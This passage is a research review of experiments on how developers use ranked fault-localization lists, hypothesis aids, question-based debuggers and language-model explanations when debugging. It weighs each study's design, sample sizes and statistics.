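A developer may say that a tool didn't help, even though it ranked the right file first, because she didn't recognize the answer. She may have opened the file, found the code plausible and moved on, as a developer could easily do with the function call in `find`. Observers can't easily see this happen. *Debugging Behaviour of Embedded-Software Developers* (2017) counts a bug as located once a participant has edited the right function, but acknowledges that he might edit it without recognizing the bug, for example by inserting a print statement. The developer may have some idea that she hasn't understood. In Böhme and colleagues' study, participants whose diagnosis differed from the consensus rated their confidence at 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for those who agreed with it.

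A correct suggestion may also be of little use because the developer already knows what is wrong. In Li and Coblenz's study, one developer worked on a page crash that a junior colleague had been unable to fix. The developer recognized the error message from experience and found the fix with a web search. Another, working on a personal project, said, "I kind of know what's wrong because I built it." A correct suggestion would have added very little to what these two knew, though it might have helped the junior colleague a lot.

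She may also have learned about the file from the tool and recognized it as relevant, but still needed something else. The developer with the faulty patient ID needed to see values from the running program, and the kernel developer needed to know that a fix existed.

These possible causes call for different remedies. If she didn't recognize the answer, an explanation or a suggested hypothesis might help. If she already knew the answer, the best a tool can do is take up little of her time. If she needed something else, the tool's makers have to find out what it was.

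The explanations can be hard to tell apart, because a file may seem obvious only after the tool has named it. Researchers could check by asking the developer for her leading suspects before showing her the list. Li and Coblenz's sessions contain clear examples of developers who already knew the answer or needed something other than a file. The sessions only indirectly support the idea that developers fail to recognize a correct suggestion, because the developers had no ranking tool.

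### What thinking aloud can show

Think-aloud studies are good for learning why developers do things and in what order. Suppose a usage log shows that a developer opened the top-ranked file for eight seconds and then closed it. She may have rejected it, failed to understand it or confirmed what she already believed. A recording of her thinking aloud might show which, and it would also show whether she had named the file before she saw the list.

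Recordings of developers thinking aloud don't capture all of their thoughts. When Piorkowski and colleagues played each session back to the participant and asked about the choices in it, they found decisions they had missed, including one that a participant made silently without moving the mouse. Li and Coblenz note that people who think aloud tend to talk about their immediate actions more than their larger goals and plans. That could partly explain why Lawrance and colleagues heard so much about scent and so little about hypotheses, since the next click is easier to put into words than a theory of the bug. It could also partly explain Li and Coblenz's own finding that developers rarely state testable hypotheses.

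An audience can also change how people work. Li and Coblenz asked participants to treat the researcher as a new member of the team, and one said it felt like ordinary work with a colleague. But another, after carefully saving a finished change, admitted to being less diligent at times on personal projects. The streamers switched between stages of debugging more often than the observed participants did, a median of 9 times compared with 4. Li and Coblenz suggest that participants were being careful in front of a researcher while streamers kept up the pace for their viewers, though the two groups also worked on different projects. *Navigate, Understand, Communicate* (2017) had developers work in pairs, which makes talking more natural, but a pair may find things that neither developer would have found alone. In a study of a tool, participants may also read its output closely because a researcher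 has just handed it to them.

Small studies of this kind cannot establish how common a failure is. If 24 percent of developers fail to recognize a correct suggestion, a random sample of 11 would include no such developer about one time in twenty. If 3 of 11 developers in a sample failed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 61 percent. These calculations assume a random sample, which volunteers are not. The choice of sessions also limits the findings. Li and Coblenz left out streams in which AI did most of the debugging, so their theory describes developers who largely do the work themselves.

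These sessions also can't show how much time a useless suggestion wastes. Thinking aloud can slow people down, and Li and Coblenz's participants also stopped to answer the researcher's questions. A developer who spends six minutes on a useless suggestion while explaining herself might have dismissed it in one minute alone. Even if she would have taken six minutes alone, that time might not all have been wasted, because some of what she read may have helped her find the bug later.

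## Experiments that gave developers ranked fault locations

Measuring how much a ranked list helps developers takes a controlled experiment, though recordings of developers at work can suggest why someone might pass over a correct suggestion. Researchers had run few such experiments before 2011. Parnin and Orso counted fewer than 100 participants across all the earlier user studies of debugging tools they could find, and many of the programs used had under 100 lines.

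Later experiments have given conflicting results. Two found little or no gain in speed, one found that professionals with a list fixed bugs in less than half the time they took without one, and another found that people with a list found more bugs but were not reliably faster. Language models have since overtaken the kind of tools tested in all these experiments, so the results are now more useful as evidence about how people use suggestions than as a guide to current software.

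### A Tetris bug and an XML bug

Parnin and Orso recruited graduate students from software engineering courses at Georgia Tech. Some had several years of industry experience and others had hardly programmed outside their studies. Twenty-four took part in the main experiment and another 10 in a follow-up. Each participant had 30 minutes to work on each of two bugs.

The first bug was in a 2,403-line version of Tetris, where a square block rose when the player tried to rotate it. The program had the wrong setting for the number of orientations a square can have. The second was in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files, which wrongly reported that a closing tag did not match its opening tag. Participants received a description of each failure and a way to reproduce it, plus a stack trace for NanoXML.

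One group had Tarantula's ranking for the Tetris bug, and the other had it for the NanoXML bug. For the bug without the ranking, participants used only the ordinary debugging features of Eclipse, a programming environment. The ranking appeared in Eclipse as a plain list of statements, and clicking a statement opened the code at that line.

| Bug | Average time with the list | Average time without it |
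|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |
| Tetris, only the 10 people who solved both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Participants with the list were about 10 percent faster on each bug, which could easily be chance in a group this small. But a small experiment can also miss a real benefit, especially on NanoXML, which only 10 people solved in time, compared with 18 for Tetris.

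Parnin and Orso concluded from the last row that the tool helps experts with easier bugs. They call these 10 people high performers, but they chose the group based on the results, so the tool may have influenced who was in it. In a pilot with 34 other students, those with the list were also significantly faster on Tetris, so the evidence leans toward a benefit on this bug.

Parnin and Orso had expected the list to help more with the harder bug, in NanoXML, but it did not. However, the two bugs differed in more than difficulty. The faulty statement was 7th on the Tetris list and 83rd on the NanoXML list. Parnin and Orso also note that the stack trace gave everyone a place to start on NanoXML. Developers had nothing comparable to point them to the Tetris code.

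The times also don't measure one possible benefit of the list. Several people who worked on Tetris without the list stopped the failure by changing the code that calculates rotations, but left the wrong setting in place. Nobody who fixed the bug with the list did this.

### Moving the fault up and down the list

The follow-up tested whether the fault's rank matters. All 10 participants got a ranked list for each bug. Five saw the original rankings. For the other five, Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris fault down from 7th to 35th and the NanoXML fault up from 83rd to 16th.

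People spent an average of 10:12 (minutes:seconds) on the Tetris bug when the fault was ranked 7th and 12:36 when it was ranked 35th. On the NanoXML bug, they spent 15:12 when the fault was ranked 83rd and 18:30 when it was ranked 16th, so they were slower with the better ranking. Neither difference is significant.

This is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter. With five people in each group, only a very large effect would have stood out. The altered Tetris list was also less of a handicap than it seems, because a different statement from the same function had moved up from 8th to 3rd. Four of the five participants visited that statement and overcame the change. On NanoXML, 16th place is better than 83rd but still further down the list than many people will read.

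No participant in either experiment saw a faulty statement ranked above 7th, so Parnin and Orso's results can't show that a correct first suggestion fails to help. They write in their conclusion that the tool did not help with the harder bug even with an "artificially-high rank", but that rank was 16th.

The logs show that people didn't read the lists in order, except for those who solved neither bug, who nearly always went step by step. In 37 percent of their moves, people jumped more than one position, and the average jump skipped 10 positions. They also changed direction about 10 times each.

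Participants sometimes jumped around the list deliberately, looking for statements that fit their own idea of the cause, such as ones that mentioned rotation. The ranking placed the NanoXML fault 83rd, but searching the list for "index", "colon", "prefix" or "substring", terms a developer could reasonably have guessed, would have put it among the first five results.

### From reaching the faulty line to finding the bug

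In the main experiment, 10 of the 24 participants clicked on the faulty statement in the list. One then stopped using the tool, but the other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso calculate that 61 percent of the time participants spent on the list came after they had seen the fault. This is their main evidence against perfect bug understanding, the assumption that developers will recognize a fault when they see the faulty statement.

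This is good evidence that people rarely recognize a fault with certainty at first sight. It is less clear that they wasted those ten minutes, since some may have suspected the line and used the list to reach related code, or wanted to rule out other candidates first. An incorrect number of orientations is also hard to recognize as wrong before reading how the rotation code uses it.

de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization*, provide a more direct measure. Their 26 participants were students at Brazilian universities, most with some professional experience. Each debugged one program with a ranking tool called Jaguar, which used the Ochiai formula, and another program without it. The programs were jsoup, which reads web pages and has about 10,000 lines, and XStream, which converts program data to XML and has about 17,000. Twelve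 participants saw a list of suspicious lines and 14 a list of suspicious methods. To count as having found a bug, a participant had to name the faulty line and say how to fix it.

Participants never clicked on the faulty line in 27 of the 52 attempts, and none of those attempts succeeded. They clicked on it at least once in the other 25, but still didn't find the bug in 8 of them, about a third.

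With Jaguar, 18 participants reached the faulty line and 12 of them found the bug. Without it, 7 reached the line and 5 found the bug. The success rate among those who reached the line was about the same, 67 percent with the tool and 71 percent without. In these numbers, the whole benefit of the list came from getting more people to the faulty line. It did not visibly help them understand what they saw there, although the few who reached the line without the tool may have been stronger programmers.

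### Success and speed can disagree

Of the 26 participants, 12 found the bug they debugged with Jaguar's list, and 5 found the one they debugged without it. Nine participants found exactly one of their two bugs, and eight of them found the one they debugged with the list. If the list made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time.

The 12 participants who succeeded with the list took an average of 15:52, and the 5 who succeeded without it took an average of 20:28. The difference is not significant, and the groups are small. Comparing times only for people who succeed can also hide a benefit if the tool helps more people succeed. Suppose five strong developers find a bug in 20 minutes without a list and in 14 minutes with one, while seven weaker developers find it only with the list, in 25 minutes. The average time for successful attempts is about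 20 minutes either way, even though the list helped all 12.

Other experiments that de Souza and colleagues summarize had different results. In one from 2013, 40 people looked for the same XStream bug, half of them with GZoltar, a tool that displays suspicious code in interactive charts. All 20 people with GZoltar found the bug, compared with 7 of the 20 without it, and they were faster. In another, from 2020, 36 people used a tool that let them rule out suggestions and then ranked the rest again. They found no more bugs with the tool than without it, but they took less time.

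The largest experiment, with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks, also had the least favorable results. *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ranking tended not to make debugging more efficient and might even make programmers slightly worse at detecting faults. Tracking participants' attention showed that they usually just skimmed the statements the tool pointed out. Participants who looked only briefly at the code before turning to the suggestions also tended to debug inefficiently.

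According to de Souza and colleagues, participants in this experiment found more faults using the tool when it ranked the faulty statement among the most suspicious, but even then they could take longer than without it. The researchers had planted the faults in standard algorithms such as quicksort, in programs of at most 500 lines, so there was little code to search.

### Professionals with short, reliable lists

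*"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016) aimed to test ranked lists under more realistic conditions. The 36 participants worked for two Chinese outsourcing companies and had three to four years of professional experience. The study used 16 real bugs from four open-source Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines each. Each participant had about three hours for four bugs.

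The lists were artificial. For each bug, the researchers put the statements that the tests had executed in random order, then moved the faulty ones to random positions among the first five for the "accurate" tool, or between 6th and 10th for the "mediocre" one. Participants with a list saw only its top 10 statements, and nobody told them which kind of tool they had. A third group had no list.

| | Accurate list | Mediocre list | No list |
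|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed, out of 48 | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11.4 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

All three differences in time are statistically significant, but the published *p*-values are somewhat too small. For the accurate list compared with no list, the value is about one in eight billion. With 12 developers in each group, no test based on ranks could produce a value that small, so the researchers must have counted every fix as a separate observation, although each developer contributed up to four. The differences are still large, and they may understate the benefit because the averages leave out failed attempts and the group without a list had the most failures.

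One bug shows how a list can help a developer locate a fault. A statistics function gave wrong results because it divided a whole number by 2 and dropped the fraction. None of the three developers without a list fixed it. One correctly suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the many calculations in the failing test was at fault. All three developers with the accurate list fixed the bug, in 7 to 16 minutes. One of them, whose list ranked the faulty line second, paused the program there and saw a whole number where there should have been a decimal.

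Of the 24 developers with a list, 23 worked this way. They opened the first few statements, set breakpoints on them, ran the failing test and inspected the values. Because they used the list to decide where to pause the program and then looked for evidence in the running program, they didn't depend on recognizing a fault by reading a line on its own. Perfect bug understanding was therefore no more realistic here than in Parnin and Orso's experiment, but the list was useful without it.

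These developers also followed the order at the top of the list more closely than Parnin and Orso's students did. At least 18 of the 24 went through the first five statements in order, but only 8 continued in order to the sixth. After that, most picked statements at random or gave up on the list. The mediocre list still saved 10 minutes per bug, which is surprising because the fault was never in the part that people read carefully. Some developers said they compared the list with their own suspects and started with the statements that appeared in both. With only 10 entries, even a random choice from the second half had a good chance of being right.

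### When the right file comes first

The experiments described so far used lists based on test runs. In *Evaluating the usefulness of IR-based fault localization techniques* (IR stands for information retrieval), Wang, Parnin and Orso (2015) tested lists of files ranked using bug reports. According to de Souza and colleagues' summary, the study used eight bugs from SWT, a Java toolkit for building user interfaces, and each of the 58 participants did two debugging tasks, one with a ranked list and one without.

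Bug reports that named parts of the program, such as a class or method, helped participants identify the faulty file faster, but not locate the bug itself. A list with a faulty file in first place helped more when the report named no part of the program.

This fits the idea that a correct suggestion has to be new to the user to help. A bug report that names a class is easier for the tool to rank from, but the developer can read the name too. Benchmark scores that include many such reports will therefore overstate what the tool adds. Mills, Pantiuchina and colleagues (2018) note that other researchers had already questioned how useful these tools are, partly because the usual ways of evaluating them may be biased.

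De Souza and colleagues' experiment offers limited evidence on how developers do when the top-ranked method is the faulty one. This was the case in Jaguar's list of methods for XStream, and four of the five people who saw that list found the bug, compared with 3 of the 15 who worked on XStream without Jaguar. Those who saw the list still had to find the faulty line within the method, where Jaguar rated 14 other lines as more suspicious.

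In this case the suggestion was not strictly new, because the XStream bug caused a crash and the faulty method was at the top of the stack trace that everyone could see. But 24 of the 26 participants had about a year or less of experience with automated testing, and they may not have known how to use the trace. Whether a suggestion is new may depend on what a user understands from the other information, as well as on whether that information is on the screen. Five people are far too few to settle this.

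### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Lines of code | Position of the fault | Result with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnin and Orso | 24 students | 2,403 and 4,408 | 7th and 83rd | No clear gain overall; high performers faster on Tetris |
| Xie and colleagues | 207 students | At most 500 | Varied | No faster |
| Xia and colleagues | 36 professionals | 22,000 to 96,000 | Always in the top 10 | More bugs fixed, and much faster |
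| de Souza and colleagues | 26 students | About 10,000 and 17,000 | Lines 18th and 31st; methods 5th and 1st | More bugs found, but not clearly faster |

The studies differ most obviously in their participants, as only Xia and colleagues used professionals. Experienced developers may be better at judging a suggestion, and the results for Parnin and Orso's high performers also suggest this. But de Souza and colleagues' students, some of whom had programmed in Java for only a year or two, found more bugs with a list. In Parnin and Orso's top group, students with and without industry experience also performed about equally well. Professional experience is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

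Program size matters because a list mainly saves search time. In a program of a few hundred lines, a developer can read everything in the time it takes to check several suggestions. The developers in Xia and colleagues' experiment needed 26 minutes per bug without a list, nearly twice as long as Parnin and Orso's students needed for Tetris, so a list could save them more time. Older experiments on program slicing, a technique that picks out the statements that can affect a given value, fit this explanation less well. Parnin and Orso describe two teams that found no benefit from slicing in programs of about 100 and 400 lines, but did find a benefit for some bugs after switching to programs of roughly 25 to 50 lines. One team had also changed the technique and replaced the interactive tool with a printout, so the smaller programs may not explain the improvement.

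The length and quality of the list probably matter more. Xia and colleagues' plugin gave developers at most 10 statements to check, always including the faulty one. Parnin and Orso's students had a much longer list, and several gave up on it when debugging NanoXML after too many false leads. De Souza and colleagues' participants typically looked at only six different entries, although the faulty lines were ranked 18th and 31st. Many still reached the right line because other suspicious lines were close to it.

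The cleanest test of rank compares Xia and colleagues' two lists, which differed only in the position of the fault. The bugs were the same and the developers had similar experience. Moving the fault from the second half of the top 10 to the first half saved another 5 minutes. Parnin and Orso's follow-up is consistent with this, because it moved the fault only between positions outside the top five. Rank may matter a great deal near the top of a list and very little further down.

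But the simulated lists make Xia and colleagues' results more favorable than a real tool's would be. A real tool sometimes leaves the fault out of the top 10, and developers then lose time on the list and perhaps trust the tool less for the next bug. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study tools whose performance varies in this way. They also left out bugs that seemed very easy or very hard, where a list would probably help less.

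The wrong suggestions were unrealistic too, since they were random statements from the program's execution. This could have made them easier to dismiss than a real tool's mistakes, which at least fit the test results. But a random list also contains few statements near the bug that could lead a developer to the right function, and several people found the Tetris bug through such statements. Either way, the experiment shows the effect a short, dependable list could have had, rather than the effect of any tool that existed at the time.

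The experiments also differed in what other information participants had, and except for the XStream result, lists helped more when participants had less of it. Xia and colleagues gave them a failing test but no description of the bug. Parnin and Orso's list seemed to help with Tetris, where there was no stack trace, but not with NanoXML, where there was one. Wang and colleagues' lists helped most when the bug report named nothing in the code. Tests and bug reports also lead to different kinds of list. A ranking of statements can show a developer where to set a breakpoint, while a ranking of files leaves the developer to do most of that search.

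No experiment varied all these conditions separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. The most plausible explanation for the large benefit Xia and colleagues found is that almost every condition favored one. The programs were large and unfamiliar, developers had little other information, and the list was short, with few wrong entries before the correct one. Conditions in Parnin and Orso's NanoXML task were nearly the opposite.

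### Newer tools and the experiment that is missing

*Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) looked at 104 papers that cited Parnin and Orso's study and found that only 19 took up one of its recommendations. Those papers proposed better accuracy measures and ways to make results easier to understand, but there was still little research with users.

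No replication of the ranked-list experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Time Travel* (2025), one of the nearest recent studies, instead describes a tool that uses a language model to search a project's history for the change that introduced a bug. Seven developers each debugged one bug by hand and another with the tool, and they reported spending 45.6 percent less time with the tool on certain kinds of bugs. Because each developer debugged only one bug each way, a few easy or hard bugs could account for much of that difference.

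Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, ran a more rigorous comparison. They randomly assigned programmers to debug with or without language models and used a program prover to check whether each fix was correct. But a language model can explain and repair a bug as well as locate it, so the trial can't separate the value of a correct location from that of the other help.

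The tools themselves have changed greatly. In an experiment without developers, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026, *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*) planted 610 single-line faults in short Python programs and asked three AI agents to name the one faulty line. Given only the code and a description of the task, with no tests to run, the agents were right 98.2 to 99.9 percent of the time. They were still right at least 96.7 percent of the time when the researchers rewrote the programs to make them harder to follow. Most of the programs had 20 lines or fewer, and each came with a precise description, so the agents would do less well on a large project.

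Correct first suggestions, which Parnin and Orso's participants never saw, are now common, but their effect on developers is still largely unmeasured. Measuring it would require giving developers a single suggested line in a large program they don't know, making the suggestion wrong often enough that they have reason to check it, and counting the time spent on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Researchers would also have to decide whether to show the reasoning behind the suggestion. Many of Parnin and Orso's students, who received only a list, asked for explanations, which Daxerer and colleagues' agents had to submit with every line number.

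## Experiments that added explanations or hypotheses

If developers pass over a faulty line because they don't understand it, telling them what is wrong should help more than telling them where to look. Parnin and Orso's results suggested this, since most students who clicked on the faulty statement kept using the list afterward. Other experiments have given developers a likely cause, an answer to a question about the program or a written explanation of a fix. Several of these aids helped, but most also led people to the right code or revealed part of the repair, so we can't attribute all of the benefit to better understanding.

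### Two locations or two hypotheses

*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* makes the most direct comparison. Alaboudi and LaToza first watched recordings of three developers who stream their programming. One couldn't get a face-detection program to compile and spent about 20 minutes trying ideas from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Two viewers then suggested that he had not linked the program to a library correctly. With that idea, he found what he needed in a three-word web search and fixed the problem.

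For the experiment, the researchers recruited 20 students from a graduate course in software engineering, with a median of two years of industry experience. Each student debugged three web programs of 36 to 45 lines, taken from real Stack Overflow questions. Work on each bug had three stages:

- For 7 minutes, students could run the program and see a picture of the correct output, but could not see the code.
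- For 10 minutes, they could read the code and documentation, but could not run or edit anything.
- For up to 20 minutes, they could run and edit the program and try to fix it.

Students wrote down their hypotheses at every stage, so the researchers could see ideas that people might otherwise have tested and dropped without mentioning. At the second stage, each student received two possible fault locations for one bug, two hypotheses for another, and no help with the third. In each pair, the first was wrong and the second was right. Each hypothesis came with steps for testing it.

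| Help | Bugs fixed, out of 20 | Share fixed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 55% | 34 to 74% |
| Two locations | 13 | 65% | 43 to 82% |
| Two hypotheses | 16 | 80% | 58 to 92% |

In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, students fixed the bug in 16 of 20 attempts with hypotheses and 11 of 20 without help, so hypotheses made them about one and a half times as likely to succeed. Alaboudi and LaToza report "six times as likely" because they compare odds (successes divided by failures). The raw odds ratio is 3.3, and it rises to 6.2 in a model that adjusts for the bug and for the student's experience and knowledge.

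The estimate is also very uncertain. The standard error in the published model implies a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 35. The odds ratio for locations is 1.4, with an interval from 0.3 to 6.3, so locations could have done harm or helped a great deal. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that hypotheses helped, but very little about whether locations did.

The same researchers have since described the result in stronger terms. *Hypothesis-Based Debuggers* (Alaboudi, 2023) presents the sixfold improvement as relative to a fault localization tool, but the model's figure is relative to no help. The model implies a ratio of about 4.5 between the two aids. *Debugging* (LaToza, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives a figure of more than 16 without explaining why it differs from the paper's.

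Locations had no visible effect on what students understood. By the end, 12 of the 20 students with locations had written down a correct hypothesis, compared with 15 of the 20 without help. This difference could be due to chance. Neither aid significantly changed how long debugging took.

### How much the hypotheses gave away

Programs of about 40 lines leave almost nothing to search, and Alaboudi and LaToza acknowledge that locations might help more in larger programs. Their design is reasonable for testing whether a lack of understanding holds people back when the search is easy, but it can't show which aid would help more in a real project.

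The simulated tool always listed a wrong item first and the correct one second, so its top-1 accuracy was zero and its top-2 accuracy was 100 percent. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of correct first suggestions. Both aids used this order, but it may have hindered students less with hypotheses, because the test steps gave them a quick way to rule out the wrong one.

The most serious objection is that the correct hypotheses contained much of the answer. In one program, a click did nothing useful because the code had not tied the function that handles clicks to the right part of the page. The test steps for the correct hypothesis included the example `callback.bind(this)`, which is the repair with a generic function name. Another program selected every page element of a certain class and then treated the resulting collection as a single element. The test steps described the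 result as a collection whose items the programmer has to go through. A student could have followed either hint without understanding much.

The results for individual bugs don't fit this objection neatly, though. On the click bug, where the hint nearly stated the fix, 5 of 8 students given hypotheses succeeded, compared with 4 of 6 given locations. Hypotheses had their clearest advantage on the collection bug, where 5 of 6 students given them succeeded, compared with 2 of 6 given locations. These groups are too small to settle the matter.

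Test steps may be useful on their own, because Li and Coblenz found that developers' guesses are often too vague or too numerous to test. If so, part of the benefit comes from faster checking, which is a separate condition for help from whether developers recognize the answer.

Students' written comments afterward suggest that the two aids complement each other. One student who was given locations could focus on a few lines but still didn't know how to fix them. Another, who was given hypotheses, had a good idea of what the bug was but had to work out where it was. No group received both, so the experiment can't show how much an explanation adds once a developer is looking at the right line.

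A follow-up tool called Hypothesizer avoids one of the objections, because the researchers did not write its suggestions by hand for each bug. It records a program's behavior, searches the recording for patterns that match known kinds of mistakes, and ranks the resulting hypotheses, with a plan for testing each one. Alaboudi reports that developers using Hypothesizer fixed significantly more bugs than developers using traditional debuggers and Stack Overflow. It also shows relevant information from the recording, so it too combines an explanation with help in finding the code.

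### Tools built around questions

Ko and Myers (2008) designed the Whyline so developers would not have to guess what caused a program's behavior. A developer selects something in the program's output and picks a question about it, such as why a line has a certain color or why something did not happen. The tool traces the output back through the program's execution to the code responsible. On one task, novices with the Whyline were twice as fast as experts without it. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program* (2010) reports that an earlier version for Alice, a much simpler language, reduced debugging time by a factor of eight in a laboratory study.

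In a later experiment, 20 master's students looked for two bugs in ArgoUML, a software design program of about 150,000 lines. Half used the Whyline, and half used a breakpoint debugger with an otherwise identical interface. One task was to remove a checkbox from a settings window. All 10 Whyline users completed it, compared with 3 of the 10 debugger users, and the Whyline users were twice as fast. The other bug made a menu leave out a class if another class had the same name. Four Whyline users and no debugger users solved it. That difference was significant in the original analysis, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives *p* = 0.09.

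Whyline users decided more quickly that they had found the faulty method, and they were generally right. People with the ordinary debugger often read a method, spent time on related code, and never returned to the method, even when it contained the bug. These students had no ranked list, but this is good evidence that developers can read the faulty code and dismiss it.

However, the researchers concluded that the Whyline often helped people find the faulty method without helping them understand what was wrong with it. The tool can trace what a program did, but it has no information about what the program was supposed to do. The checkbox was easy to remove once someone had found the code, so the large gain on that task came mostly from help with searching. Whyline users still needed considerable time to understand the menu bug after they had found its cause.

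*Enlightened Debugging*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, describes another tool, Enlighten, which puts the questions to the developer. It starts with a ranking of the code based on test runs and picks a suspicious method call from a failing test. It shows the values that went into and came out of the call to the developer, who marks them as right or wrong. Enlighten treats her answers as extra tests, ranks the code again and picks another call. Suppose a program tries to take an item off an empty stack, and the stack's count of items drops to −1. The line that lowers the count looks harmless, but a developer who is shown the −1 can easily tell that it's wrong.

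The researchers tested Enlighten on four real bugs with 24 graduate students, who each looked for one bug with the tool and another with their usual debugging methods. On the two easier bugs, all 12 students succeeded both ways, in an average of 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 without. On the two harder ones, all 12 succeeded with Enlighten but only 7 did without it. Successful attempts on these bugs took an average of 9.5 minutes with Enlighten and 23.2 without.

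One of the harder bugs was the NanoXML bug on which Parnin and Orso's ranked list had made little difference. All six students who used Enlighten found it, in an average of 9.3 minutes. Four of the six without Enlighten found it, in an average of 24.4 minutes. This suggests that test results can help even when a plain list of lines does not, if the tool turns them into questions people can answer.

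However, Li and colleagues did not compare Enlighten with a ranked list, and they deliberately chose bugs that such lists rank badly. Enlighten also led people toward the fault while helping them understand the program, so the experiment can't separate the two benefits. The researchers let all participants ask what a piece of code was meant to do, because people in pilot sessions had given up, partly from not understanding the code. Those pilot sessions support the idea that missing understanding stops people, but the help also meant that Enlighten's users had someone to supply the knowledge they needed to answer its questions.

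More information about a program does not necessarily help developers fix bugs. Wang and LaToza (2025), in *How Omniscient Debuggers Impact Debugging Behavior*, tested Replay, a commercial debugger that records a web program's whole run so that a developer can step backward as well as forward. Twenty participants worked on Excalidraw, a drawing program with 289 source files. They fixed 9 of 20 bugs with Replay and 11 of 20 with Chrome's standard tools. Replay users were no faster, though they reran the program less often, a median of 2 times instead of 10.

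Replay let developers go to any moment of the run but gave them little guidance about which moment mattered. On one bug, participants could see that a value was corrupt but, unlike Whyline users, had no direct way to find the code that had set it. All the participants were new to Replay, and its interface changed partway through the study, so experienced users might do better.

### Explanations from language models

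A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong suggestion as easily as for a right one. An explanation helps developers judge suggestions if it makes them more likely to accept right ones and less likely to accept wrong ones. An explanation that makes them more likely to accept both is only persuasive. An experiment must include wrong suggestions to distinguish these two effects.

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes an experiment with AutoSD, a system in which a language model generates a hypothesis about a bug, tests it by running the program in a debugger, determines whether the result supports the hypothesis, and eventually writes a fix. The record of these steps serves as the explanation. Fourteen students and six professional developers each judged six fixes, four right and two wrong, and saw AutoSD's explanation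 for three of the six.

Participants took about as long with an explanation as without one. Of the 12 fixes, they judged seven more accurately with the explanation and two less accurately. Five of the seven gains were on the six bugs from real projects, and two of those five were on wrong fixes, so the explanations did more than make people likelier to accept a fix. On one artificial bug, though, the participants who answered incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only about five people judged each fix with the explanation and five without it, and a split of seven to two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18).

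People's opinions of the explanations did not always match the explanations' effect on their judgment. Only 16 percent liked the explanation for one of the wrong fixes, yet participants judged that fix more accurately when they saw the explanation. More than half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD, but only one of the six professionals was. Professionals complained that the explanations were wordy and unrelated to the program's specification or business purpose, so they had to check them carefully and still gained little. The Whyline had much the same limitation.

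AutoSD's explanations were probably informative because they reported real test results. In a separate comparison, the researchers had the language model make up the debugger's output instead of running the program, and the share of runs that produced a fix that passed the tests fell from 73 to 63 percent. With real output, fixes were 12 percentage points more likely to pass when the model signaled that it was done than when it didn't, but with made-up output they were 11 points less likely to pass. A reader would have had trouble telling the two kinds of explanation apart.

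Other ways of showing reviewers evidence from the running program also look promising. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) reports that an interactive comparison of how programs run cut debugging time in program repair by a third.

Explanations can also be clearer without being more useful. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) used a language model to rewrite Python error messages in two versions, one short and practical, the other with more guidance on how to reason about the error. Participants in an online experiment rated the rewritten messages, especially the short ones, as more readable and less mentally demanding than the originals. But they did not fix significantly more bugs with the rewrites, and they needed about as much time and as many attempts. An error message already identifies the error and usually a line of code, so a rewrite may be easier to read without adding any information.

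Programmers who can use a language model freely do not necessarily understand a bug better. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, programmers could get explanations as well as complete fixes. The researchers called the results "not great advertisement for AI support for debugging", but warned that it would be simplistic to conclude from the raw number of solved tasks that the models did harm.

Wrong explanations can lead reviewers to accept wrong fixes. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,756 explanations from three research systems that repair programs and labeled them by hand as correct or incorrect. In one example, a method returned a piece of text without checking that the text existed. One system identified the missing check and added it. Another incorrectly identified returning the text as the mistake,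 and its fix was wrong but passed every available test. A reviewer who saw a confident explanation alongside passing tests would have had good reason to accept the fix.

The explanation could also have warned her, if she knew the code well enough to see that its reasoning made no sense. Nguyen Tung and colleagues want to automate that check by asking the same model to explain fixes for altered versions of the program and looking for contradictions in its answers. On average, 92 percent of the explanations their method flags as wrong are wrong, but it catches only 64 percent of the wrong ones. If these averages held across the whole collection, roughly half of the explanations it let through would still be wrong. Current coding agents probably make far fewer mistakes than these research systems did, so the share of wrong explanations should be lower today. That could also make reviewers less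 watchful when a wrong explanation does appear.

### Cause or sign of skill

In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, students who had a correct hypothesis by the end of the second stage had about five times the odds of fixing the bug (*p* = 0.01). This doesn't prove that the hypothesis helped, because a strong programmer is more likely both to guess the cause and to write a working fix. The analysis adjusted for years of experience and score on a nine-question test of web technologies, but these are crude measures of skill. It also pooled all 60 sessions, including the 20 in which the researchers had just given students the correct hypothesis.

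Researchers disagree about how much good hypotheses depend on experience. LaToza notes that this experiment produced no evidence that more experienced or knowledgeable students formed better hypotheses. *How Developers Choose Debugging Strategies for Challenging Web Application Defects* (2025), however, concludes that experience and familiarity with the code are key to forming correct hypotheses. The experiment had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed such a relationship. Familiarity with the code is also different from general skill, and the students had little chance to gain it because they had never seen the programs before.

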